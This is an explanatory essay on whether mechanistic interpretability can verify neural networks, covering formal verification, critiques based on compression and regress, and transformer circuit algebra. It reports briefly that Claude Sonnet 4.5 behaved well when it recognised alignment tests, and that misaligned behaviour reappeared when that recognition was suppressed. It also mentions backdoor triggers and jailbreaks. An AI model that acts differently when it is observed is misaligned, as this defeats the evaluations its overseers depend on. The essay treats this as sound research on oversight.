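# Can mechanistic interpretability verify AI systems, or does it only move the complexity?

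## What it means to verify a neural network, and what reverse engineering is meant to add

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that reverse engineers trained neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Verification is an older discipline, long used for ordinary software and hardware. Verifying a system means establishing that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, or bounding how often it fails. The exact statement of the property is the specification. A certificate is a proof, or the record of a computation, that someone else can check without trusting whoever produced it.

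Verification and mechanistic interpretability are connected because nobody writes a neural network's program. Engineers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and training then sets what may be billions of numbers. An auditor can read the code of ordinary software but has only these numbers when checking a network. Researchers hope that reverse engineering could supply the missing code, and that the code would be easier to verify than the numbers.

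### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps grouped into layers. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each result is the output of one neuron.

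*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a network small enough to run by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden neurons give 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

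Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its result. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer processes each token separately, using a bank of neurons typically four times as wide as the stream. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 of these pairs of layers. After the last pair, the network converts the total into a score for every possible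 next token.

A feature is a property of the input or context that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of neuron values. Single neurons rarely match one concept each. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes some interference between features, which stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

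Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. He added that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation to see what changes. If the circuit fully accounts for the behaviour, overwriting everything outside it should not change the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network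 actually computes. The Dallas explanation is plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the network had linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin" because the two names often occur together, and the "Texas" feature had no effect on the answer.

### Testing, local verification and global verification

Most assurance about AI systems today comes from testing on samples, but a system that passes every test may still fail later. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons how to bound the risk of a complication they had not yet seen. After n operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

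The same rule applies to a model that passes 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 0.001. So 3,000 passes cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with ten million queries a day would fail close to 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million passes, each with a reliable judgement of whether the answer was acceptable.

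Even that arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. The assumption fails when an attacker searches for the worst input, and it can also fail when the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction that tracked this recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at roughly 8%. More samples from the same tests would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the error.

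Verification replaces the list of samples with a region. In local verification the region is a small neighbourhood of one input, and the usual property is that no small change flips the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard form. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius ε:

for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x).

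Here argmax picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the input is a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, each of which may change by up to one brightness step out of 255. Counting only whole steps, the neighbourhood contains about 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to test one by one, but a single proof can cover them all. The proof applies only to that neighbourhood, so the next photograph needs its own.

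Global verification covers the whole permitted input space. The toy network shows how to compute a bound that holds across that space. Its first hidden neuron receives a sum between 0 and 2, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second receives a sum between −1 and 1, so the ReLU sometimes replaces it with 0. Athavale and colleagues enclose the bend in the ReLU's graph in a straight band, because straight lines are easy to carry through further layers, and add a slack term for the band's width. They obtain a certified output range of 0 to 3 for every permitted input.

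That range is correct but loose, since the true maximum is 2. A verifier can tighten it by splitting the problem into two cases, with the second neuron on or off, because the network is exactly linear in each case. In a larger network, each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so a hundred such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

The best tools still combine bounding with splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, where each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, in an image classifier, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. But the properties are mostly local, and the architecture matters a great deal. One benchmark uses vision transformers,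 which are closely related to language models. Its proposers limited them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, with few layers and heads, because transformers are so hard to verify. On a set of image classifiers trained to be certifiable, a leading tool gave no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 local tasks, and on 14% of the tasks for one network.

Global properties can be verified only for much smaller networks. A benchmark of safety conditions for control systems requires a proof over the entire state space, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Global robustness is harder still, because it compares every pair of nearby inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that the previous state of the art handled 15 ReLU neurons and that their own tool handles 500. They also had to weaken the property, because any classifier that uses more than one label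 has a boundary where neighbouring inputs get different labels. Their version requires the labels to agree only where the network's confidence is high for both inputs.

In the contest's sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns sentences into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the tools verify a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons that sorts those points. The guarantee covers boxes drawn around the points for a sentence's paraphrases, but not the language model that produced the points. Across the contest, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The contest does not yet require a proof when a tool reports that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

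### What an explanation could contribute

We can also read the toy network instead of bounding its output. It computes x₁ + x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to x₁ + max(x₁, x₂). This formula is shorter than the network and exactly equivalent to it. Since both inputs are between 0 and 1, it is easy to see that the output cannot exceed 2, without a slack term or a case split. Reverse engineering is meant to provide similarly useful descriptions of networks that matter in practice.

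Advocates of mechanistic interpretability have set ambitious goals for it. Bereska and Gavves write that the field aims to "completely specify a neural network's computation", potentially in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. Amodei describes the goal as a "highly precise and accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. He argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit in particular, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

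Amodei's concrete targets are more modest than the image. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years. Detecting most problems is diagnosis, and a clean scan does not show that a patient will stay well under all conditions, though a doctor learns something from it. Elsewhere in the essay he aims for verification, hoping to set bounds on the range of possible errors and to "systematically block all jailbreaks". A claim about all jailbreaks needs an argument that covers every input, and a scan that works most of the time does not provide one.

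### The ambitious and the pragmatic programme

Researchers have since disagreed about how much understanding to aim for. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim, which is to "fully understand how neural networks work". He compares this to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through code. He argues that understanding why a safety method works gives some warning before it stops working on a future model. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation quality he and his colleagues can devise, so the field uses weaker ones.

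The pragmatic programme uses whatever partial insight helps. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, presented the team's change of course in a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including its own, and now judges methods by whether they solve a measurable task connected to safety. Its prime example is the Sonnet 4.5 case. The direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. They had only a very incomplete picture of what was going on inside the model, but they still got a better estimate of its behaviour. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the 8% is not an upper bound.

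Nanda had already explained what this means for verification in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other techniques, but he could not see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. His team calls the ambitious programme one bet among several and does not rule out that it could succeed with time and investment.

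The missing tenth matters more for verification than for diagnosis, because it may contain a rare failure. A commenter on Gao's post argued against the ambitious side that answering even one specific question about a network with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. That seems to require keeping all of the network's detail in mind. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts reports and rejects an older suspicion that faithful explanations grow along with the systems they explain until they are useless to us.

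Neither worry applies to the toy network, because its explanation fits on one line and anyone who knows school algebra can check it. For a real network, somebody has to find the explanation, write it down, show that it is faithful and then derive the property from it. Each step takes work, so explaining a network may not reduce the total work of verifying it.

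## The argument that complexity is moved and not removed

Critics give three reasons to expect that explaining a network saves no work overall. A model may contain too much for any readable explanation to cover, the tools that produce explanations also need checking, and some computations may have no shortcut. Writing each argument out as premises and a conclusion makes it easier to see where it could fail.

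### Compression

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott made the argument from size in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think researchers want two things that conflict: a highly detailed description of a huge model, and a description short enough for a person to work with. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced model's abilities lie in its weights, a file of terabytes.
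2. An explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could have been orders of magnitude smaller.
4. Models that small cannot do the same work.
5. So any explanation that a person can grasp leaves out most of what the model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

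The second premise limits understanding to what one person can hold in short-term memory. But engineers understand an operating system without holding all of it in mind, by reading one module at a time and relying on a description of what the other modules do. Hinton's remark excludes simple rules, but it doesn't exclude a rulebook of ten thousand pages, though nobody has managed to write one.

The third premise relies on file size as a measure of how much the model does, but training may need a much larger network than the finished function requires. The AI Frontiers essay itself notes that models often behave largely the same overall after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that the file's size overstates the complexity of at least the ordinary behaviour.

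Still, the gap is so large that the critics do not need their premises to be exactly right. Even compressing a terabyte a thousandfold would leave a gigabyte, about as much text as a thousand long novels.

### What counting proves

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) gives the argument a mathematical form. He treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed language that computes a function.

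The limit comes from counting. There are only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of at most k bits, so at most that many functions have a program that short. For example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of ten inputs that are each 0 or 1. A function that returns 0 or 1 assigns an output to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 1,000 bits. Even if each computed a different function, they would cover fewer than one function in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Almost every function of ten inputs therefore needs a program about as long as the list of its 1,024 outputs.

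For a typical function, an explanation that is right 90% of the time still needs roughly half the length of a perfect one. Suppose an explanation may be wrong on up to 102 of the 1,024 combinations, just under 10%. Each description then covers every function that differs from it on no more than 102 combinations, which is at most 2⁴⁷⁹ functions. Together, all descriptions under 500 bits cover fewer than one function in 2⁴⁵, or one in 35 trillion.

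The parity function is at the other extreme. It returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its list of outputs is as long as that of any other function with the same number of inputs, and changing any single input changes the output, but one line describes it without exceptions. The same line describes parity for a hundred inputs, where the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of the model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that matches it on every input. That length can be far smaller than the weight file. For example, a terabyte of weights that computed parity would still have a one-line explanation. So the theorem does not determine how far a particular network can be compressed, and no general method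 can compute this, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

### Stored facts and learned algorithms

A network that does well on inputs it never saw in training must have picked up some regularity, because the outputs of a random function can't be predicted from one another. If someone picks a function of ten binary inputs at random and reveals 1,000 of its 1,024 outputs, the other 24 remain as unpredictable as coin flips. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) bases its defence of the field on this link between generalisation and regularity. They argue that networks generalise to the extent that they learn structure, and that structure allows a description to be shorter than the data. They also note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never generalise.

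Language models both memorise facts and use general methods. If a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people, an explanation that states them all cannot be much shorter than a megabyte, because each date takes about 8.5 bits. No model could store the sums of all the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, but the method taught in schools for adding them fits into a few lines.

The *mechanism* for recalling birthdays may also be short to describe: the model recognises a name and retrieves the date attached to it. Whether that is enough depends on the property we want to verify. The way the model encodes dates might guarantee that it never answers "31 February", but no description of the mechanism can guarantee that it never gives a wrong date, because that depends on every stored entry. A hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes a model drop its safeguards, could work like one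 more entry, so the rare failure that matters most for safety may be in the part of the model that is hardest to compress.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have memorised some answers or rely on bundles of faulty heuristics. They propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

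Even a very short description of a network may be of no use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Those lines, the training data and a record of every random choice completely describe the trained network, because rerunning the training with them would reproduce it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) objects that the description would have to include ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. A network that learns Go by playing against itself needs no such dataset. A few pages of code could describe it fully, but reading them would not tell us which positions it misplays.

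*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) discusses the view, now held by some computer scientists, that "to understand is to compress". Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that a zip file is also a compression, and it isn't obvious that anyone understands a document better after zipping it. To verify a property, we need a description from which we can derive it with reasonable effort, and the shortest description may not allow that.

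### Regress

The next argument concerns tools. Researchers rarely read features directly from the neurons of a large language model. They train a dictionary, a learned set of parts into which they decompose the model's activations, and look at which parts are active. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the activations from a few active units at a time. The argument then goes:

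1. A safety claim based on an explanation is only as reliable as the tool that produced the explanation.
2. The tool is a complex trained system and can be wrong.
3. Checking it takes another tool at least as complex.
4. So the chain of checks either never ends or ends in a tool that we have to trust unchecked.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the twenty most active dictionary units before and after. They measured overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the overlap was 0.27 in the worst layer, and 0.05 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Across eight other combinations of model and dictionary, the worst-layer overlap after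 a single synonym swap was between 0.37 and 0.70. In one example, the active units indicate the "pathogen" sense of "culture" before a synonym swap and workplace culture after it, so an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the dictionary. The same small changes altered the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so even a perfect dictionary should have shown some difference.

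The third premise is weaker. Remmelt, who published a list of fourteen objections to mechanistic interpretability on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2022, claims that monitoring the local effects of any unit of code takes strictly more code than the unit contains. That may be plausible for effects that spread through the outside world, though the list contains no proof. The claim is false for many properties of a program's output. For example, one line of code can check whether a number exceeds 2, however large the program that produced it.

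### Irreducibility

An astronomer can work out where the Earth will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. Some systems allow no such shortcut. The essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* takes its definition from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram: a system is computationally irreducible if no program can simplify its computations. Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

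1. Nobody can predict what an irreducible system will do without going through all of its steps.
2. An advanced AI system acting in a complicated world is irreducible.
3. So no explanation can predict its behaviour more cheaply than running it in that world.

Remmelt gives the example of a busy beaver, a tiny program that runs for as long as a program of its size can before stopping. Often the only way to find out whether such a program stops is to run it.

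The second premise is weak for a single token, because a language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers and anyone with the weights can run it. The premise is more plausible for an agent that writes thousands of tokens, where each token influences the next and the outside world responds in between. Interpretability methods are also weakest for such agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

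The conclusion is about predicting everything the system does, but verification only requires showing that the system has a specified property. Suppose a program starts at 1, and at each step it computes a whole number in some very complicated way and adds twice that number to its current value. It stops if the value becomes even. We may have no shortcut for finding the millionth value, but we know the program never stops, because adding an even number to an odd one always gives an odd one. Running the program could not prove this, no matter how long we waited.

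So irreducible behaviour can still have properties that are easy to prove. The difficulty is finding a property that matters for safety and that every step preserves as reliably as this program preserves oddness. Looser predictions are easier to make. Nobody can list a strong chess program's moves without running it, but we can confidently expect it to beat a beginner. That forecast, though, does not bound how often the program will blunder.

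### Explaining one property at a time

The same reply weakens the compression argument, which assumes that an explanation must account for the whole model. Proving that the toy network's output never exceeds 3 requires only the maximum values of its two hidden neurons, 2 and 1, not the formula for the whole network. Rao also finds that an explanation covering only a region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in that region.

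But, as the commenter on Gao's post pointed out, someone has to show that the parts left out do not matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an MLP layer that retrieves facts about Paris. An experiment may show that this layer contributes to the answer, but not whether other parts do the same job. Finding one path is enough to show that a model *can* produce a piece of information, but to show that it cannot, we have to rule out every path, so we have to examine the rest of the network too.

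Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people always interpret a network at a chosen scale of precision. A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guarantees about a critical system may need a much more precise one.

### Finding, checking and trusting

An answer that takes enormous effort to find can be easy to check. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking the answer by multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds. If explanations are like this, the effort of finding them matters less, because one team does the search and everyone else only has to check the result.

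However, the search may have to be repeated. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 DeepMind analysis of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers identified a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those neurons performed less well, so the neurons were only part of the explanation.

Some claims are also much easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm that an input makes a model fail by running the model on it. The claim that no such input exists covers every input and may have no short proof. Even a short explanation can take a lot of computation to confirm. We can test whether a network with ten binary inputs computes parity by running it on all 1,024 combinations. With a hundred inputs, the explanation is just as short, but the same test takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs, so any practical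 check has to be based on the weights.

The best answer to the regress comes from proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check mathematical proofs. A large and fallible program, or an AI model, can search for the proof. A much smaller program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Users have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to read in full, but not the program that found the proof.

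Interpretability could use the same division of labour. A researcher could take a hypothesis about how a network works from a dictionary, a language model or a hunch, turn it into a proof about the weights, and test the proof with a small checker. A wrong hypothesis wastes effort but cannot produce a false certificate. The regress argument's third premise then fails, because the checker can be far simpler than whatever found the proof.

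A small checker does not make the proof small, and for a large network the proof could be too long to produce. The checker also establishes only the formal statement it receives. Ladner and Althoff show how much can remain outside that statement. They adapted existing verifiers to prove that a sparse autoencoder stays close to the activations it is supposed to rebuild:

for every h in the region, ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ.

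Here h is a list of activations, SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the inequality means that no entry is off by more than δ. Retraining the autoencoder with this test in mind lowered the certified δ in one GPT-2 layer by about 90%. But the region surrounds activations that Ladner and Althoff collected at that layer, because the verifiers cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model. Even after retraining, they could prove for only two or three of the twenty most active units that the unit would stay among the top twenty. A unit also gets its label, such as "pathogen", from a summary of the inputs that activate it, and a small δ does not make the summary correct.

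### Five places where complexity can reappear

These arguments and replies suggest five places to look when someone claims to have made a network easier to verify:

- The length of the explanation. A million unrelated birthdays take up a megabyte, however clearly someone presents them.
- The unexplained remainder, meaning the part of the network's computation that the explanation does not account for. Anyone can shorten an explanation by leaving more out.
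- The cost of the search, in computing power and in researchers' time, including the cost of starting again when the model or the task changes.
- The interpreter, meaning everything that turns weights and activations into an explanation and has to be trusted for it: the dictionary, the mapping between explanation and network, the model that writes the labels and the human reader.
- The specification. "The model never deceives its users" is a short sentence, but a version that a machine could check would have to settle what counts as deception in every context.

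Total complexity does not have to stay constant when a network is explained. A network that computes the parity of ten inputs can be explained in one line that leaves nothing out, and running it on all 1,024 possible inputs confirms the explanation. No dictionary of features is needed, and the same line serves as the specification. For larger networks, an improvement in one place often means more bits, errors, computing time or required trust elsewhere, and these are not measured in the same units. A shorter explanation alone therefore doesn't show that a network has become easier to verify.

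## What the transformer circuits framework establishes exactly, and where exactness ends

We could check an explanation of the ten-input parity network by running the network on every input. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so an exact explanation has to come from its weights. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues rewrote small transformers as sums of terms that each have a readable meaning, without changing any output. To do so, they used models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, and left biases (constants that a layer adds) and normalisation (a rescaling of the residual stream before each layer reads it) out of their equations.

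### One attention layer as a sum of paths

A matrix is a table of weights. Multiplying it by a list of numbers gives a new list, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. Let t(i) stand for the token at position i of a text, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. A one-layer model then works as follows:

1. The embedding matrix E turns the token into the start of its residual stream, x(i) = E t(i).
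2. Each attention head h gives every position j up to and including i a weight Aₕ(i, j). The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head reads each x(j) through its value matrix Vₕ, averages the results using these weights, and writes the average back through its output matrix Oₕ.
3. The unembedding matrix U turns the final stream into s(i), a list with a score for every possible next token.

Together, the steps give

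s(i) = U ( E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) OₕVₕE t(j) ).

Multiplying out the bracket gives

s(i) = UE t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · UOₕVₕE t(j).

Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion. The term UE t(i) is the direct path, on which the current token affects the output without passing through a head. It can only express which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds one more term. The two formulas are equal for every input, which a reader can check with a few lines of matrix algebra.

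The attention weights come from a separate calculation. Each head has a query matrix Qₕ and a key matrix Kₕ, which give every pair of positions a raw score:

aₕ(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ QₕᵀKₕ x(j).

The symbol ᵀ swaps rows and columns, so that the result is a single number. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into weights:

Aₕ(i, j) = exp(aₕ(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(aₕ(i, k)),

where k runs over all positions up to i. (The models also add information about position to the queries and keys, which these formulas omit.) The product QₕᵀKₕ is the head's QK matrix, and it determines where the head attends, meaning which positions get large weights. The product OₕVₕ is the OV matrix, and it determines what the head copies from those positions into the stream.

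### Reading the matrices

Multiplying the QK and OV matrices by E and U turns them into tables of scores for pairs of tokens. An entry in the expanded QK table is the raw score when a token such as "in" attends to an earlier token such as "keep". An entry in the expanded OV table is the amount that attending to "keep" raises the score of a next token such as "mind". Elhage and colleagues call the combination "keep … in mind" a skip-trigram.

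This separation lets us predict mistakes from the weights. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Whenever the head attends to "keep", its OV table boosts "mind" and "bay" regardless of the current token, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in their models.

But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A one-layer model with 12 heads of the size Elhage and colleagues typically used has about 79 million weights. Its direct path and 24 head tables have 62.5 billion entries in total, so the exact explanation has nearly 800 times as many entries as the network has weights. They compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a large database, because no mystery remains about how it works but nobody could hold its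 contents in mind.

Researchers summarise the tables to shorten them, and the summaries are approximate. The most common summary is that a head "copies tokens", meaning that attending to a token raises that token's score. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture tend to raise one another's scores. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying.

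Elhage and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue test can mislead. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, attending to "A" might change the scores of "A" and "B" by −1 and +2, while attending to "B" changes them by −3 and +4. The matrix of these changes has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to "A" lowers the score of "A". Positive eigenvalues are good evidence that a head copies on average, but they do not prove that it copies any particular token.

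The path expansion is exact, but proving a limit on what the model can do takes a further argument. Suppose we want to prove that "bay" never outscores "mind" right after "in". The direct path contributes a fixed difference between the two scores. Each head contributes an average over the tokens in the text, so it cannot add more than the largest difference in its OV table. If the direct path puts "bay" 9 points behind and none of the 12 heads can add more than 0.5, then "bay" stays at least 3 points behind in every possible text.

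If each head could add 1 point, "bay" could still lead by 3 points under the same argument, which would then prove nothing. This would be true even if no text makes all the heads attend to the worst tokens at once. A tighter proof would have to use the QK tables too. Researchers have since used this algebra to prove accuracy bounds for tiny transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers.

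### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output, so they can build on what the first-layer heads computed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. In V-composition, a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved, and the pair acts like one "virtual" head whose OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. In Q-composition and K-composition, a first-layer head's output becomes part of the second-layer head's query or key, which changes where the second-layer head attends.

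With 12 heads in each of the two layers, the formula for the output has 169 paths, of which 1 is direct, 24 go through a single head and 144 go through a virtual head. The second layer's raw attention scores also expand. Each score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, and the stream entering the second layer is a sum of 13 parts at each position, so each head's score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

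The most important example of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Take the text "Aunt Sally met Aunt", with one token per word. The model should predict "Sally", and it can do so in three steps:

1. At every position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes its identity into the current stream. The stream at "Sally" now contains the information that "Aunt" came before it.
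2. At the final "Aunt", the second-layer induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Sally", because K-composition has put "preceded by Aunt" into that key.
3. The induction head attends to "Sally", and its OV matrix raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

In the algebra, step 2 depends on one term of the raw score. If head 1 attends only to the previous token and head 2 is the induction head, the term is

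t(i)ᵀ Eᵀ Q₂ᵀK₂ O₁V₁E t(j−1).

It compares the current token with the token just before position j. If the matrix between them has large values on its diagonal, the score is high when the two tokens are the same.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the tokens were random and knowing which words usually follow which could not help. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it does not prove that the mechanism works on every text.

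Softmax makes such a proof harder. Suppose the match gives "Sally" a raw score of 6 and every other position gets 0. With the four positions in the example, "Sally" gets 99% of the weight. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest these models accept, the same raw score gives it only 16%. So a proof that the head copies the right token also has to put an upper bound on the scores of all the other positions.

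The original description of the circuit was also incomplete. The path expansion was correct, but a bug in the researchers' tool for finding its important terms made one diagram show a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. Their later correction shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Too many paths to list

In a model with L attention layers and H heads per layer, a path can skip each layer or pass through one of its heads. This gives 1 + H choices per layer and (1 + H)ᴸ paths in total. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. The raw attention scores in the last layer expand even further. The query and the key each have 13¹¹ parts, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ pairs for every head in that layer.

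*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) had already derived the same path structure to study how stacks of pure attention lose the differences between tokens. For verification, the structure shows how an exact explanation can become unusable as a model gets deeper.

The number of paths overstates the problem, though, because the network adds them all up in 12 steps without listing any. We can also avoid listing them by drawing a graph of which parts read from which. If we count one connection for each pair of parts, the 12-layer model has 9,793 connections. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses such a graph for a small model with two attention layers and two MLP layers. That graph has 23 connections, including those that feed the queries and keys. A graph like this is complete and compact, but someone still has to work out what each connection carries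 and what each part does with it.

Researchers could also keep only the short paths, such as the 9,649 out of 2.3 × 10¹³ that pass through two heads or fewer. But leaving out the rest is safe only if their *total* effect is small. Even if each changed a score by just 10⁻¹³, together they could shift it by 2.3 points.

Elhage and colleagues measured such totals by ablation. They ran a two-layer model several times with its attention weights held fixed, allowing longer paths each time, and compared how well it predicted the text. The 144 virtual heads made little difference to average performance on the texts they used, but a rare text could still depend on one of them.

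### What the expansion holds fixed

The formula for a one-layer model is linear in the tokens only when the attention weights are held fixed, and those weights depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, where the first records the attention weights and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the scores are a linear function of the tokens, so each token's contribution can be worked out separately. If we change one word in the text, the recorded weights no longer apply.

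Two cases covered every input to the toy network with two hidden neurons. Attention weights vary continuously, so a transformer has no finite list of cases to check. An expansion with the attention weights frozen explains exactly what the model did with one text, but verification requires knowing what it would do with other texts.

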